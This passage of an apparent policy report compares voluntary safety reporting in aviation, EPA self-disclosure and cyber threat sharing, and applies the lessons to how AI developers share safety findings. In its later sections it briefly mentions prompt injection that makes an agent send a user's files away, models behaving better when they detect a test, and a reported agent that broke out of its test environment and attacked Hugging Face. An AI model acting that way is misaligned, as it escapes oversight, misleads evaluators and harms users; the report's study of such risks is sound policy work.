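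Interviews are a good way to study trust, but they cannot show whether disclosures prevented accidents. Many of the people Mills interviewed had built or worked in the programmes, so they had reasons to think well of them. The fieldwork also took place when ASIAS was only a few years old.

### Pooled flight data and Part 193

The FAA and the industry started ASIAS in 2007 to look for dangers that become visible only across many flights or several airlines. Airlines contribute ASAP reports and data from their aircraft's recorders, and the FAA adds radar tracks. According to the NTSB, the programme has access to hundreds of thousands of safety reports, recorder data from more than 32 million flights and radar data from more than 120 million. Participants can request only aggregated results.

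Airlines share this material partly because of a 1996 statute and the regulation that implements it, 14 CFR Part 193. The FAA can designate voluntary safety information as protected if it finds that disclosure would discourage people from providing it and that the information helps the agency's safety work. The FAA must then withhold it from anyone who files a public-records request. Under Part 193, an airline knows in advance whether its information is protected, whereas it took a long court case to establish that the NRC could keep INPO's reports confidential. The FAA may still release information to correct a continuing danger or support a criminal case, and may release it without names to explain a rule change.

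Disclosure exemptions don't stop courts from ordering a company to hand over its own copy of a report. In 2008 a federal court in Kentucky refused to treat Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) reports as privileged in lawsuits over the 2006 crash of a Comair flight at Lexington.

ASIAS also restricts what accident investigators can see. Under a 2012 memorandum, the NTSB may request information only about specific US airline accidents. The ASIAS executive board must approve each request and anything the NTSB wants to publish from the response. The NTSB therefore cannot freely search the pooled data for dangers that have not yet caused a crash.

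### Close calls over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and an Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. It was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001, according to General Aviation News' *NTSB* (2026). The jet was about to land on runway 33, and the helicopter was following Route 4, a published helicopter path along the river. A helicopter flying over the east bank at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below a plane on a normal approach to that runway. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

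The FAA regulates airlines and runs the air traffic control system. It had designed the route and had evidence of the danger in several sets of records.

| Record of helicopters and planes near the airport | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Close calls in pilots' ASAP reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 |
| Close calls in controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011 to August 2023 | 26 |
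| Close calls in controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 |
| Close calls in ASRS | 1988 to 2024 | 33 |
| Tracked within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 |
| Tracked within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 |

The airport handled 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings during the period covered by the last two rows, according to KBIA (2025), a public radio station. That is one of the wider encounters for every 62 take-offs and landings. Many of these encounters were probably legal, because controllers often let helicopter pilots keep clear of planes by eye (visual separation). The 85 closest encounters, about two a month, are harder to dismiss.

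People reported only a small fraction of these encounters, but their reports helped to explain them. The reports described helicopters above their altitude limits, single controllers handling both helicopters and planes, and confusion around runway 33. One pilot changed course about 400 feet above the ground to avoid a helicopter. In April 2024 another pilot, approaching a different runway, reported that a helicopter had passed about 300 feet below without any warning from controllers, and suggested better separation between helicopters and planes.

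The FAA also had software that picked out risky encounters for its staff to review. NTSB chair Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress that the software had flagged 874 encounters near the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA staff classified none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in those years. The reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. NRC inspectors had made a similar mistake with the leak at Davis-Besse.

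ASIAS had access to data on how close aircraft came to each other but did not actively monitor it. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, belonged to ASIAS but could not see the radar-based data, and the Army did not take part at all. Helicopter operators were often unaware that their aircraft had set off collision alarms in airliners, and one changed its procedures when it found out.

After a near miss between a military helicopter and a regional jet in 2013, a working group of controllers in the airport's tower recommended moving or removing the part of Route 4 beside the airport. The FAA did neither, and members of the group recalled that senior managers gave them little explanation. The group also asked the FAA to mark the most dangerous spots on helicopter charts. The FAA refused, and one reason it gave was that the term "hotspots" referred to movements on the ground.

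In *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the NTSB found that the probable cause included the FAA's placement of the helicopter route, its failure to review the available data and its failure to act on recommendations. The NTSB also listed the lack of effective data sharing between the FAA, aircraft operators and others as a contributing factor.

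More confidentiality probably would not have prevented the collision. Controllers said they were comfortable using their voluntary reporting programme, and the FAA had the reports. But some FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems within the agency, and one specialist would not talk to investigators until her retirement was final. A promise not to punish people for their own mistakes does little to protect someone who complains about management.

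Radar data need much less secrecy than personal reports because nobody has to volunteer them. The NTSB recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of such encounters and promptly notify everyone involved. With that information, the Army and the helicopter companies could have seen the pattern around Route 4 without seeing any confidential reports.

Bryan Bedford, the FAA's administrator, largely accepted the diagnosis. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *FAA Response to the NTSB Final Report on the DCA Accident*, he said the problem was not a lack of data but "a failure to translate that data into action." The FAA removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts in March 2025, three days after the NTSB issued an urgent recommendation. It then analysed traffic at airports nationwide and found that the agency relied too heavily on visual separation.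 In March 2026 it suspended the use of visual separation between helicopters and planes near busy airports. It has also set up a safety office that reports directly to Bedford.

The NTSB does not think this is enough. In September 2026 it called 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'*). One dispute concerns equipment that would show pilots nearby aircraft and sound an alert. A later study by the National Academies, covered in AVweb's *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*, found that the FAA had not consistently used safety information to spot new hazards or check whether its fixes worked. The inspector general had found much the same weakness in the voluntary disclosure programme 12 years earlier.

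### The accident record

In *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2021), the FAA says that voluntary reporting programmes "significantly contributed" to the country's commercial aviation safety record. That record is very good. No crash of a US passenger airliner killed more than one person between the Colgan Air crash near Buffalo in February 2009 and a collision in January 2025.

It is much harder to say how much of this is due to reporting, because flying became safer for several reasons at once. Collision-avoidance systems became compulsory on large US airliners by the end of 1993, and better warnings of approaching terrain followed. Engines became more reliable and training improved. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint group of government and industry, put the fall in fatality risk between 1998 and 2008 at 83%, and credited new aircraft and regulations as well as its own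 work. ASIAS began only in 2007, so it can't explain most of that fall, although older programmes such as ASRS and ASAP may have helped.

Researchers cannot easily separate these causes by comparing airlines, because nearly all the large ones joined the voluntary programmes. They also cannot rely on the number of reports, which may rise because flying has become more dangerous or because employees have become more willing to report.

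Major crashes are also too rare to reveal small changes in risk. If the true rate were one every eight years, there would still be about a 14% chance of going 16 years without one. The long gap before 2025 is therefore weaker evidence about any single programme's effect than it may seem, and one disaster does not prove that the programmes failed.

The clearest evidence of a benefit comes from individual hazards that somebody reported and fixed. In 2011, an airline disclosed that it had flown an aircraft four times with an expired battery. It traced the mistake to its parts-tracking system, corrected the system, and had reported no further cases by the time of the 2014 audit. Nobody has counted how many disclosures end this way, and the FAA's files could not provide a count because so many of them do not record whether the fix worked.

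## Factories that report their own violations

The evidence on self-reporting is better for factories than for airlines. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforces federal pollution law, offers factories much the same bargain that the FAA offers airlines, and it keeps inspection records on hundreds of thousands of sites. Economists and legal scholars have used those records to study how regulators treated facilities that reported their own violations.

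### The Audit Policy

The EPA introduced its Audit Policy in December 1995. Fines for pollution violations generally have two parts. One reflects the seriousness, or "gravity", of the violation, and the other recovers the money the company saved by breaking the rule. According to the EPA, a company that meets the policy's nine conditions pays none of the gravity part, but the agency may still collect the savings.

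The company must find the violation through an environmental audit or a compliance management system, not through monitoring that the law already requires. It must disclose the violation in writing within 21 days, before the EPA or anyone else would probably have found it. It must then correct the problem, usually within 60 days of discovery, take steps to prevent a repeat, and cooperate with the agency. A company that meets every condition except systematic discovery, perhaps because an employee found the problem by chance, gets a 75% reduction in the gravity part.

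Of the other two conditions, one excludes violations that caused serious actual harm, may have presented an imminent and substantial danger, or broke the terms of an order or consent agreement. The other excludes repeat violations, meaning the same or a closely related violation at the same facility within three years, or a pattern of violations across the owner's facilities within five.

Both deadlines start running when any officer, director, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation has occurred or may have occurred. A junior technician's well-founded suspicion can therefore be enough to start them. A company that takes all 21 days to disclose normally has 39 days left to fix the problem.

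Companies file most disclosures through eDisclosure, an online portal that the EPA unveiled in 2015. It automates requests for extensions and the resolution of some cases, according to Crowell & Moring's *EPA Unveils Significant Changes to Its Audit Policy Procedures* (2015). Companies report possible crimes directly to EPA staff, and the agency will not recommend prosecution if the company acted in good faith and met the applicable conditions. Companies that have just bought a facility also report to EPA staff, and they get special terms for violations that began under the previous owner.

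The EPA offers mainly leniency, with little secrecy. It promises not to routinely request audit reports to start investigations, but it does not hide who has disclosed violations. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) used a list of the facilities that had disclosed in 2001, obtained through a Freedom of Information Act request.

### When reporting pays

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) works out the basic economics. Let *p* be the probability that the regulator catches a violator, *s* the fine for those it catches, and *r* the fine for those who report themselves. A violator will report if *r* is no greater than *p* × *s*.

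Suppose the regulator has a 20% chance of catching a certain violation and fines a company $500,000 if it is caught. A company that stays silent faces an expected fine of $100,000. If the regulator charges self-reporters just under $100,000, reporting is cheaper. Deterrence hardly changes, because a company that would gain less than about $100,000 from the violation still does better by obeying the rule.

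The regulator saves money because it doesn't need to inspect companies that have already confessed. Suppose 300 of 1,000 factories break the rule and each inspection costs $10,000. Without self-reporting, the regulator has to inspect a fifth of all the factories, which costs $2 million. With it, the 300 violators report, and the regulator inspects a fifth of the remaining 700 for $1.4 million. Those 140 inspections will find nothing, since every violator has reported, but the regulator has to keep doing them. If it stopped, *p* would fall to zero and nobody would have a reason to report.

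The result depends on several assumptions. In the basic model, companies care only about how much they expect to pay on average, though Kaplow and Shavell show that companies that dislike risk gain even more from swapping an uncertain fine for a certain one. Inspections in the model always reveal the truth, and the fine is the only consequence of confessing. In reality, confessing may also lead to lawsuits, bad publicity or an inspector noticing other problems. The most important assumption is that the company already knows it has broken the rule.

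Under the Audit Policy, unlike in the model, the EPA can still collect what the company saved by breaking the rule. Take two violations, each with a total fine of $500,000 and a 20% chance of detection, so the expected fine for staying silent is $100,000. In one, the company saved $10,000 by not filing a report. With the gravity part of the fine waived, it would pay only that $10,000 if it confessed. In the other, the company saved $200,000 by not installing a filter, so confessing would cost it twice the expected fine. The EPA has good reason to reclaim these savings, since a company could otherwise break a rule on purpose, confess and keep the money. But as Stafford points out, reclaiming them makes the policy most attractive for violations that saved the company little.

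### Why companies may not look

*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) explains that companies can audit themselves more cheaply and effectively than regulators can, but fear that the regulator will use the results against them. A lower fine for reporting does not fully solve this problem because the audit itself is expensive.

Suppose an audit costs $30,000 and has a 10% chance of uncovering the $500,000 violation. A company that skips the audit has an expected fine of 0.1 × 0.2 × $500,000, or $10,000. Even if the regulator forgave the whole fine, the audit would save the company only $10,000. FirstEnergy had a similar incentive not to look when it put off improving access to the reactor head at Davis-Besse.

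A regulator that wants companies to look for violations therefore has to require the search or reward it separately. The Audit Policy offers a modest reward by raising the penalty reduction from 75% to 100%, but in this example the increase is too small to pay for the audit.

### Inspections after a disclosure

Stafford studied about 631,000 facilities under federal hazardous-waste rules, of which 325 had disclosed a violation of some environmental law in 2001. She asked how disclosing affected a facility's chance of being inspected in 2002. Facilities that expect an inspection have more reason to disclose, so she estimated the decision to disclose and the decision to inspect together. To separate the two, she used state laws that give self-reporters immunity from civil penalties, which should encourage disclosure without changing whom inspectors choose to visit.

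On average, disclosure reduced the chance of an inspection in the following year by four-fifths. The reduction was larger for the typical facilities in the table.

| Typical facility | Chance of inspection without disclosure | Chance after disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| All facilities | 1.87% | 0.04% |
| No violations found in 1997–2001 | 1.57% | 0.12% |
| At least one violation found in 1997–2001 | 15.33% | 0.08% |

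The last row is the most worrying. After disclosing, a typical facility with a poor record was about a twentieth as likely to be inspected as a typical facility with a clean record that had disclosed nothing. A regulator might have good reasons to trust a company that reports its own violations, but this is a lot of trust to place in one with a poor record.

The exact figures deserve caution because they cover one programme and one year, and depend on few inspections. Even if all 325 disclosers had faced the 15% inspection rate of facilities with poor records, regulators would have inspected only about 50 of them. When Stafford restricted the analysis to about 35,000 large producers of hazardous waste, disclosure still reduced inspections, but the estimate was less certain.

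She also used state laws to compare leniency with secrecy. Some states grant immunity from penalties, while others grant audit privilege, which keeps audit documents out of legal proceedings. Immunity raised a typical facility's chance of disclosing a violation from about 0.02% to 0.04%, while privilege made no significant difference. This supports the view that companies want lower penalties more than secrecy, although neither kind of law had a significant effect among the large waste producers.

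Facilities that regulators had often inspected were also more likely to disclose violations. This fits the theory that a company has more reason to confess when it is more likely to get caught. But other research has found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increase companies' use of the policy.

### Compliance after a disclosure

Lighter inspection makes sense if companies that report their own violations go on to behave better. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also shifted enforcement away from these companies, which Toffel and Short thought was warranted.

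An earlier version of their research, Toffel and Short (2008), examined facilities under the Clean Air Act and divided them by past record. After committing to self-policing, facilities with clean records had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators gave them an "inspection holiday." The study found no good evidence of either effect at facilities with poor records.

This conflicts with Stafford's finding that facilities with poor records got the largest reduction in inspections. The studies covered different programmes, air pollution and hazardous waste, whose inspectors may have behaved differently. If the air inspectors reduced scrutiny only for facilities with clean records, they were choosing sensibly which facilities to watch less. Stafford's data suggest that the hazardous-waste inspectors were not, but she did not measure whether the facilities' compliance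 later improved.

Even the improvement at cleaner facilities may have causes other than the disclosure. A company might disclose because it has just hired a better environmental manager, who would have reduced pollution anyway. Research on hazardous-waste producers in Michigan found that auditing had no significant effect on long-term compliance.

Short's later research on hundreds of industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act suggests that self-policing works only under certain conditions. *Virtue or Else*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, reports that regulators got better results by watching companies than by warning them. If so, a long break from inspections could undermine the improvement that was supposed to justify it.

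### Trivial disclosures

The main objection to the policy is that companies may confess to trivial violations to keep inspectors away from serious ones. Pfaff and Sanchirico raised this possibility after comparing disclosures in the EPA's files from 1994 to 1999 with violations the agency had found itself. More than 90% of the disclosed violations concerned reporting or record-keeping, and disclosures were less likely than the EPA's own cases to concern emissions. The EPA had pointed to the policy's record as a success, but Pfaff and Sanchirico thought the small size of the disclosed violations put this in doubt.

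Trivial disclosures do not prove that companies are hiding anything. The policy excludes many serious violations, including those that caused serious harm and those that a company found through compulsory monitoring, which is how many emissions problems come to light. The EPA can also collect the money a company saved by not complying, which discourages companies from disclosing expensive violations. Even an honest company would therefore mostly report paperwork errors. Some of these errors matter, because fire crews rely on companies' reports of the chemicals stored at a site.

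Stafford showed that a strategy of disclosing trivial violations could work, because disclosure reduced inspections so much, but not that companies used it. If many did, disclosers should perform worse afterwards, but Toffel and Short found that on average they performed better. They found no clear improvement at facilities with poor records, so the strategy is harder to rule out there.

Toffel and Short argue that a voluntary act is a reliable sign of good behaviour only if it is too burdensome for a badly run company to fake. Admitting a violation is a greater burden than joining most voluntary environmental programmes, but admitting to a late form is a very small one. A regulator could therefore reduce inspections in proportion to how serious the disclosed violation was, or only for companies with good records.

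Few facilities use the policy, which has limited the damage from any abuse. In 2001, about 5 in every 10,000 hazardous-waste facilities disclosed a violation, while regulators caught 1 in 100. Nearly 90% of the facilities had not been inspected in five years, so most had little scrutiny to avoid by disclosing. Disclosures do not appear to have grown much, either. Nearly 28,000 facilities made them between 1995 and 2020, according to EHS Daily Advisor's *A Look at EPA's Audit Policy and Voluntary Self-Disclosure*. That averages about 1,100 a year, close to the 1,158 in 2001.

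### Softer enforcement since 2025

The Audit Policy was still in effect in June 2026, with the same conditions and penalty reductions, but EPA enforcement had changed. In December 2025 the agency's acting enforcement chief, Craig Pritzlaff, told staff to put compliance ahead of prolonged negotiation and aggressive enforcement (Fish and Walkley, 2026, *Client Notice EPA Memorandum*). A few months earlier, *Environmental Auditing and Penalty Mitigation* (D'Angelo and Green, 2025) had described a shift towards compliance assistance and voluntary disclosure and presented it to companies as an opportunity.

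It is unclear whether this will produce more disclosures. If the chance of getting caught in the earlier example fell from 20% to 10%, the expected fine would fall to $50,000, and no company would expect to save money by reporting itself for a fine of just under $100,000. Stafford's results also suggest that companies disclose less when they expect fewer inspections.

*Trump Administration's EPA Audit Policy*, a law firm's briefing from August 2025, argues the opposite, that companies disclosed more willingly during Trump's first term because they had less fear of heavy-handed enforcement. Both effects are possible, since softer enforcement makes companies less afraid to disclose violations but also lowers the risk of not reporting them. However, the law firm has an interest in selling advice on disclosure, and the theory and Stafford's data give more reason to expect disclosures to fall.

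### Findings that break no rule

Most of these incentives depend on a fine, and an AI developer often faces none. If a test shows that its model can help with a cyberattack, the developer has usually broken no rule. The fine in Kaplow and Shavell's formula is then zero, so the developer expects no penalty for staying silent, while a report could still delay the model's release.

A legislature can change this by making failure to report an offence. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of hit-and-run laws, which generally make it a crime for a driver not to report an accident. US law also penalises companies that fail to report releases of hazardous substances, separately from any penalty for the release itself. The formula then applies to the failure to report, and the result depends on the chance that somebody discovers that failure. That chance may be small for a test result that exists only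 in a developer's files. A regulator could raise it by inspecting test records or protecting employees who come forward.

A duty to report would not make developers look for problems. It might even discourage testing, because a developer cannot be punished for failing to report a danger it never found. Rules that punish developers for not reporting therefore also need to require testing, or at least reward it.

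Governments could also offer relief from legal liability, an idea that entered the US debate on AI incidents in 2026. Lighter inspection may suit a factory that has filed an overdue form, but it would be a poor reward for a developer that has just found a dangerous capability in its model, because that developer probably needs more attention.

In Stafford's model, a factory can also find a violation, fix it and tell nobody. For a local leak, this is nearly as good as reporting it, because the repair removes the danger. But a rival's AI model may have the same weakness, and a developer that quietly fixes only its own model leaves the rival and its customers exposed. AI regulators therefore have a reason to encourage developers to report even the problems they have already fixed.

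## Sharing cyber threats, and sharing findings among AI developers

Companies that defend computer networks also benefit from hearing about weaknesses that others have already fixed. An attacker who gets into one bank through a flaw in its email software will probably try the same flaw at the next bank. Since 2015, a US law has protected companies that share such information with each other or with the government. Sharing is voluntary, so the law sets no deadlines. In 2025, the leading AI developers made a similar private agreement with each other, but no statute was written to protect it.

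### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share two kinds of information for a cybersecurity purpose. A "cyber threat indicator" describes an attack or a weakness that an attacker could use, such as a malicious internet address, a flaw in a program or a method of exploiting it. A "defensive measure" is a technique for detecting, preventing or limiting an attack, such as a rule that blocks a certain kind of email. Before sharing either one, companies must remove any personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat.

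The liability clause protects companies from lawsuits over the sharing itself. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), a court must promptly dismiss a case against a private company for monitoring systems or sharing indicators in accordance with the Act. When a company reports to the government, this protection generally depends on using the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) official system. The clause does not cover the breach being reported, so a customer whose data the attackers stole can still sue over poor security.

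The antitrust clause lets competitors exchange indicators and defensive measures, and help each other deal with a threat, without breaking competition law. It does not let them fix prices, divide up markets, organise boycotts or exchange plans for future competition.

The Act also exempts the shared information from federal and state public-records laws. An agency must withhold it and does not have to show that it is commercially confidential, unlike the NRC, which had to show this in court for INPO's reports. Companies also keep any trade-secret protection and legal privilege the information had before they shared it.

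Under CISA 2015, regulators may not use what a company shares to regulate or take enforcement action against its lawful activities, but they may use it to inform rules on the security of information systems. Federal agencies may use the information for cybersecurity purposes, to prevent death, serious injury or serious economic harm, and to prosecute certain crimes, including identity theft and espionage. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) describes the Act more narrowly, as limiting agencies to cybersecurity purposes.

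### What the auditors found

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, runs the official system, Automated Indicator Sharing. It opened in 2016 and is free to join. Software checks each submission for personal information, analysts review anything it flags, and the system sends the indicators to the other participants in machine-readable form.

The department's inspector general (DHS OIG) has audited the system every two years. These figures come from the latest audit, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

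| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Most participants received information without sharing any. According to DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020), 2 of the 188 participants shared indicators with CISA in 2017, and 9 of 252 did so in 2018. The Act had made it legally safer to contribute, but a company could get the same feed without contributing. AI developers face the same collective action problem when they decide whether to share incidents.

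The totals therefore depended on a few large contributors. They collapsed in 2022 after one federal agency stopped sharing because of unspecified security concerns, as The Record reported from the inspector general's 2024 audit. They recovered in 2024 mainly because a cybersecurity platform joined that March. It supplied 89% of the indicators in the public feed and 83% of those in the federal one. Without it, the 2024 total would have been less than 2.3 million.

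Participants also had trouble using what they received. For the 2020 report, auditors asked 17 of them about quality, and 11 said the indicators lacked the context needed to decide what to do. A hospital that receives only an internet address, for example, cannot tell who is using it, what they are after or whether blocking it would cut off a legitimate service. Some indicators were false alarms. Five participants called the programme effective or helpful. DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) reported the same complaint about context, and its auditors could not confirm CISA's claim that the volume of indicators had grown by 162%.

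CISA had put few people on the work. In 2017 and 2018 the system had no dedicated staff, and its manager went from spending half their time on it to a fifth. By 2025 it cost about $1 million a month to run. The 10 private participants who spoke to the auditors that year found it useful, but the auditors had approached 135 organisations, and satisfied ones may have been more likely to reply.

Companies also share outside the automated system, through industry centres, email and meetings. The Act protects these routes too, and they can carry more explanation. The Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) found that sharing had improved across the government in 2023 and 2024, and reported no known harm to privacy or civil liberties. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) credits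 the Act with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that attacked US telecommunications networks. The law firm says the collaboration helped contain the attackers and led to warnings for 80 countries. That is a better sign of value than a count of indicators, although companies under attack by a foreign state might have called the FBI anyway.

### A law with a series of expiry dates

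Congress set the Act to expire after ten years, and it lapsed at the end of September 2025 as the federal government shut down. The law that reopened the government on 12 November revived the Act until 30 January 2026. It lapsed again for a few days before President Trump signed another extension on 3 February, retroactive to the original expiry and valid until 30 September. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) notes that this extension changed only the expiry date.

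A further stopgap in September 2026 moved the expiry to 11 December. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) describes Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, as the main obstacle to a longer renewal, because he wants the law to address concerns about free speech. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that the House put a renewal until 2035 into its annual defence bill, and that 35 business associations asked Congress on 1 November to keep it there. But the Senate had not begun to debate its own version of the bill, after a vote to start debate failed in July. In mid-November the Act was still due to expire on 11 December.

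The gap in 2025 seems to have had little effect on how much companies shared, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026). This doesn't show that the protections are unnecessary, because the gap lasted only about six weeks and companies had good reason to expect Congress to restore the law. They may be less willing to start new efforts under a law that could lapse within weeks. In 2026 the Treasury set up Gold Eagle, a clearing house where companies and agencies jointly find and patch software flaws as AI makes them easier to exploit. Industry groups told House leaders that Gold Eagle depended on the Act's protections.

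### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as a non-profit to work on the safety of the most capable AI models. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all six companies had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information.

- Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as a form of words that gets round its refusals.
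- Threats are attempts to misuse, manipulate or steal models.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon.

The third category goes well beyond the 2015 Act because it lets a developer warn others about what a model can do before any attack has happened. It is also the category most like the safety findings a government would want.

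xAI, France's Mistral, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign the six-company agreement. If one of the six finds a trick that works on most language models, the agreement gives these other developers no right to hear of it. Governments are not parties either, so a member that wants to tell an official has to use a separate channel.

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect "distillation" by Chinese competitors. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. This raises a safety concern because the copy may lack the original's safeguards, but the three companies also had a strong commercial reason to cooperate. It is less clear that a member would volunteer a finding that embarrassed it or delayed its own product.

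The Forum has little power to make a reluctant member share. Unlike INPO, it has neither grades nor an insurer to back it up.

### What developers promise in their own policies

Anthropic described a similar arrangement before the Forum's agreement, in an undated statement titled *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*. It said it was testing a process with other AI laboratories for disclosing significant risks and remedies to each other. It modelled this on the computer security practice of privately telling a software maker about a flaw so that it can issue a fix. Anthropic promised to share with governments only what it learned about running such a process, not the risks themselves.

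Most leading developers have also published safety frameworks, which set out how they will test for catastrophic risks and what they will do if they find one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded 12 of these against 65 weighted criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice from the 12 frameworks on every criterion would score 54%, so much stronger promises are evidently possible. For risk governance, the category that includes transparency, the median was 20%, and combining the best practices would score 75%.

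The wording explains many of the low scores. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Promises to tell governments can be just as vague. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind said it aimed to inform the appropriate authorities if a model reached a dangerous capability level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, and that it might consider telling other outside organisations. This leaves the company to judge whether the risk is material, whether its own safeguards have dealt with it and which authority is appropriate. Anthropic's policy at the time was firmer, committing the company to notify a US government body if a model needed more than the company's baseline protections, but the notice could be a single sentence without test results.

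The grades measure companies' written policies, and a developer with a vague policy may still promptly tell officials about an alarming finding. The study's benchmark also came from SaferAI, where its authors worked, and other researchers might weight the criteria differently. Even so, an official who needs to know in advance what a company will report cannot rely on a policy that says "may consider", because the company could report nothing and still comply with it.

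### AI findings that are not cyber threats

The 2015 Act would protect some of what AI developers learn, but not the findings that worry governments most, because its definitions concern threats to information systems and the data on them. The table applies those definitions to six possible findings. The answers are interpretations of the statute, not court rulings.

| Finding | Would the Act protect a company that shares it? |
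|---|---|
| Hackers try to steal a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works | Yes |
| Hidden text on a web page makes an AI agent send its user's files to a stranger | Very probably |
| A model finds an unknown flaw in widely used software | Yes for the flaw; doubtful for test scores showing how good the model is at finding flaws |
| A form of words gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus | Doubtful, because the safeguard protects people, not a computer system |
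| A test shows that a model can help to make a biological weapon | No |
| A model behaves better when it detects that it is in a test | Probably not |

A single incident can produce some information that counts as a cyber threat indicator and some that does not. In summer 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, as CNA reported. The flaws it exploited and the internet addresses it used would count as indicators. An account of how OpenAI had trained the agent, and why it ignored its limits, mostly would not, but other developers would need that account to keep their own agents from doing the same. A cautious lawyer might let engineers share the addresses but not the explanation, which would leave recipients without context, the same problem the auditors found at CISA.

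The House's defence bill would add a definition of AI to the Act and address the use of AI for cybersecurity. These changes might settle whether a company may use an AI tool to defend its network, but they would not make the result of a biology test count as a cyber threat.

If a developer voluntarily sends such a result to the government, an agency can probably withhold it from the public under *Argus Leader*. But the developer would have no special defence against lawsuits over the sharing, no antitrust exemption and no promise that regulators would not use the information.

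Congress could extend the Act to all serious AI safety findings, but the limit on regulators would cause problems. Building a model with a dangerous capability is usually lawful. If a developer reported that capability under the Act, a regulator could not use the report to restrict the model and would have to obtain the evidence another way. That limit is tolerable when a company shares a list of malicious addresses, because the company is normally the victim, but it makes much less sense when the company's own product is the danger. The clauses on lawsuits, antitrust and public records would be easier to apply to AI.

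### When rivals coordinate

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, but a purely technical warning carries little risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and a warning about a flaw in AI safeguards has much in common with such information. However, in December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which left companies with less guidance. In its report on distillation, Bloomberg said that uncertainty about antitrust law was limiting what the AI companies shared.

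Capabilities of concern are harder to discuss safely. Suppose a developer tells its rivals that its unreleased model can design a dangerous pathogen. The warning may help them test their own models, but it also reveals how advanced the new model is and perhaps that its launch will be delayed. If the companies then agree that none of them will release such a model until they have better safeguards, they have jointly restricted what customers can buy. They might have an excellent reason, but US courts have often refused to accept public safety as a defence for agreements that suppress competition. The 2015 Act's exemption would not help, because it covers exchanging information and assistance, not joint decisions about when to launch a product.

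Developers can reduce the risk by having the Forum's staff or an outside lawyer remove launch dates and commercial details before a finding goes to competitors. Each company then decides separately what to do about its own model. A government body could also receive the finding and warn other developers, including those outside the Forum. If that body ordered them all to delay a release, they would be obeying the law rather than agreeing among themselves, but the body would need the legal power to do so.

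## Government testing of AI models before release

AI developers take a legal risk if they agree to hold back a dangerous model, but each can show its own model to the government. Since 2024, several have let government evaluators in the United States and Britain test models before release. At a nuclear plant or a factory, the company usually learns of a problem first and has to decide whether to report it. In these tests, the government's experts may find the problem first and report it privately to the company. The company then decides what to do, because neither CAISI, the US evaluator, nor UK AISI can order it to fix anything.

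### The American agreements

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In August 2024, CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST said the institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

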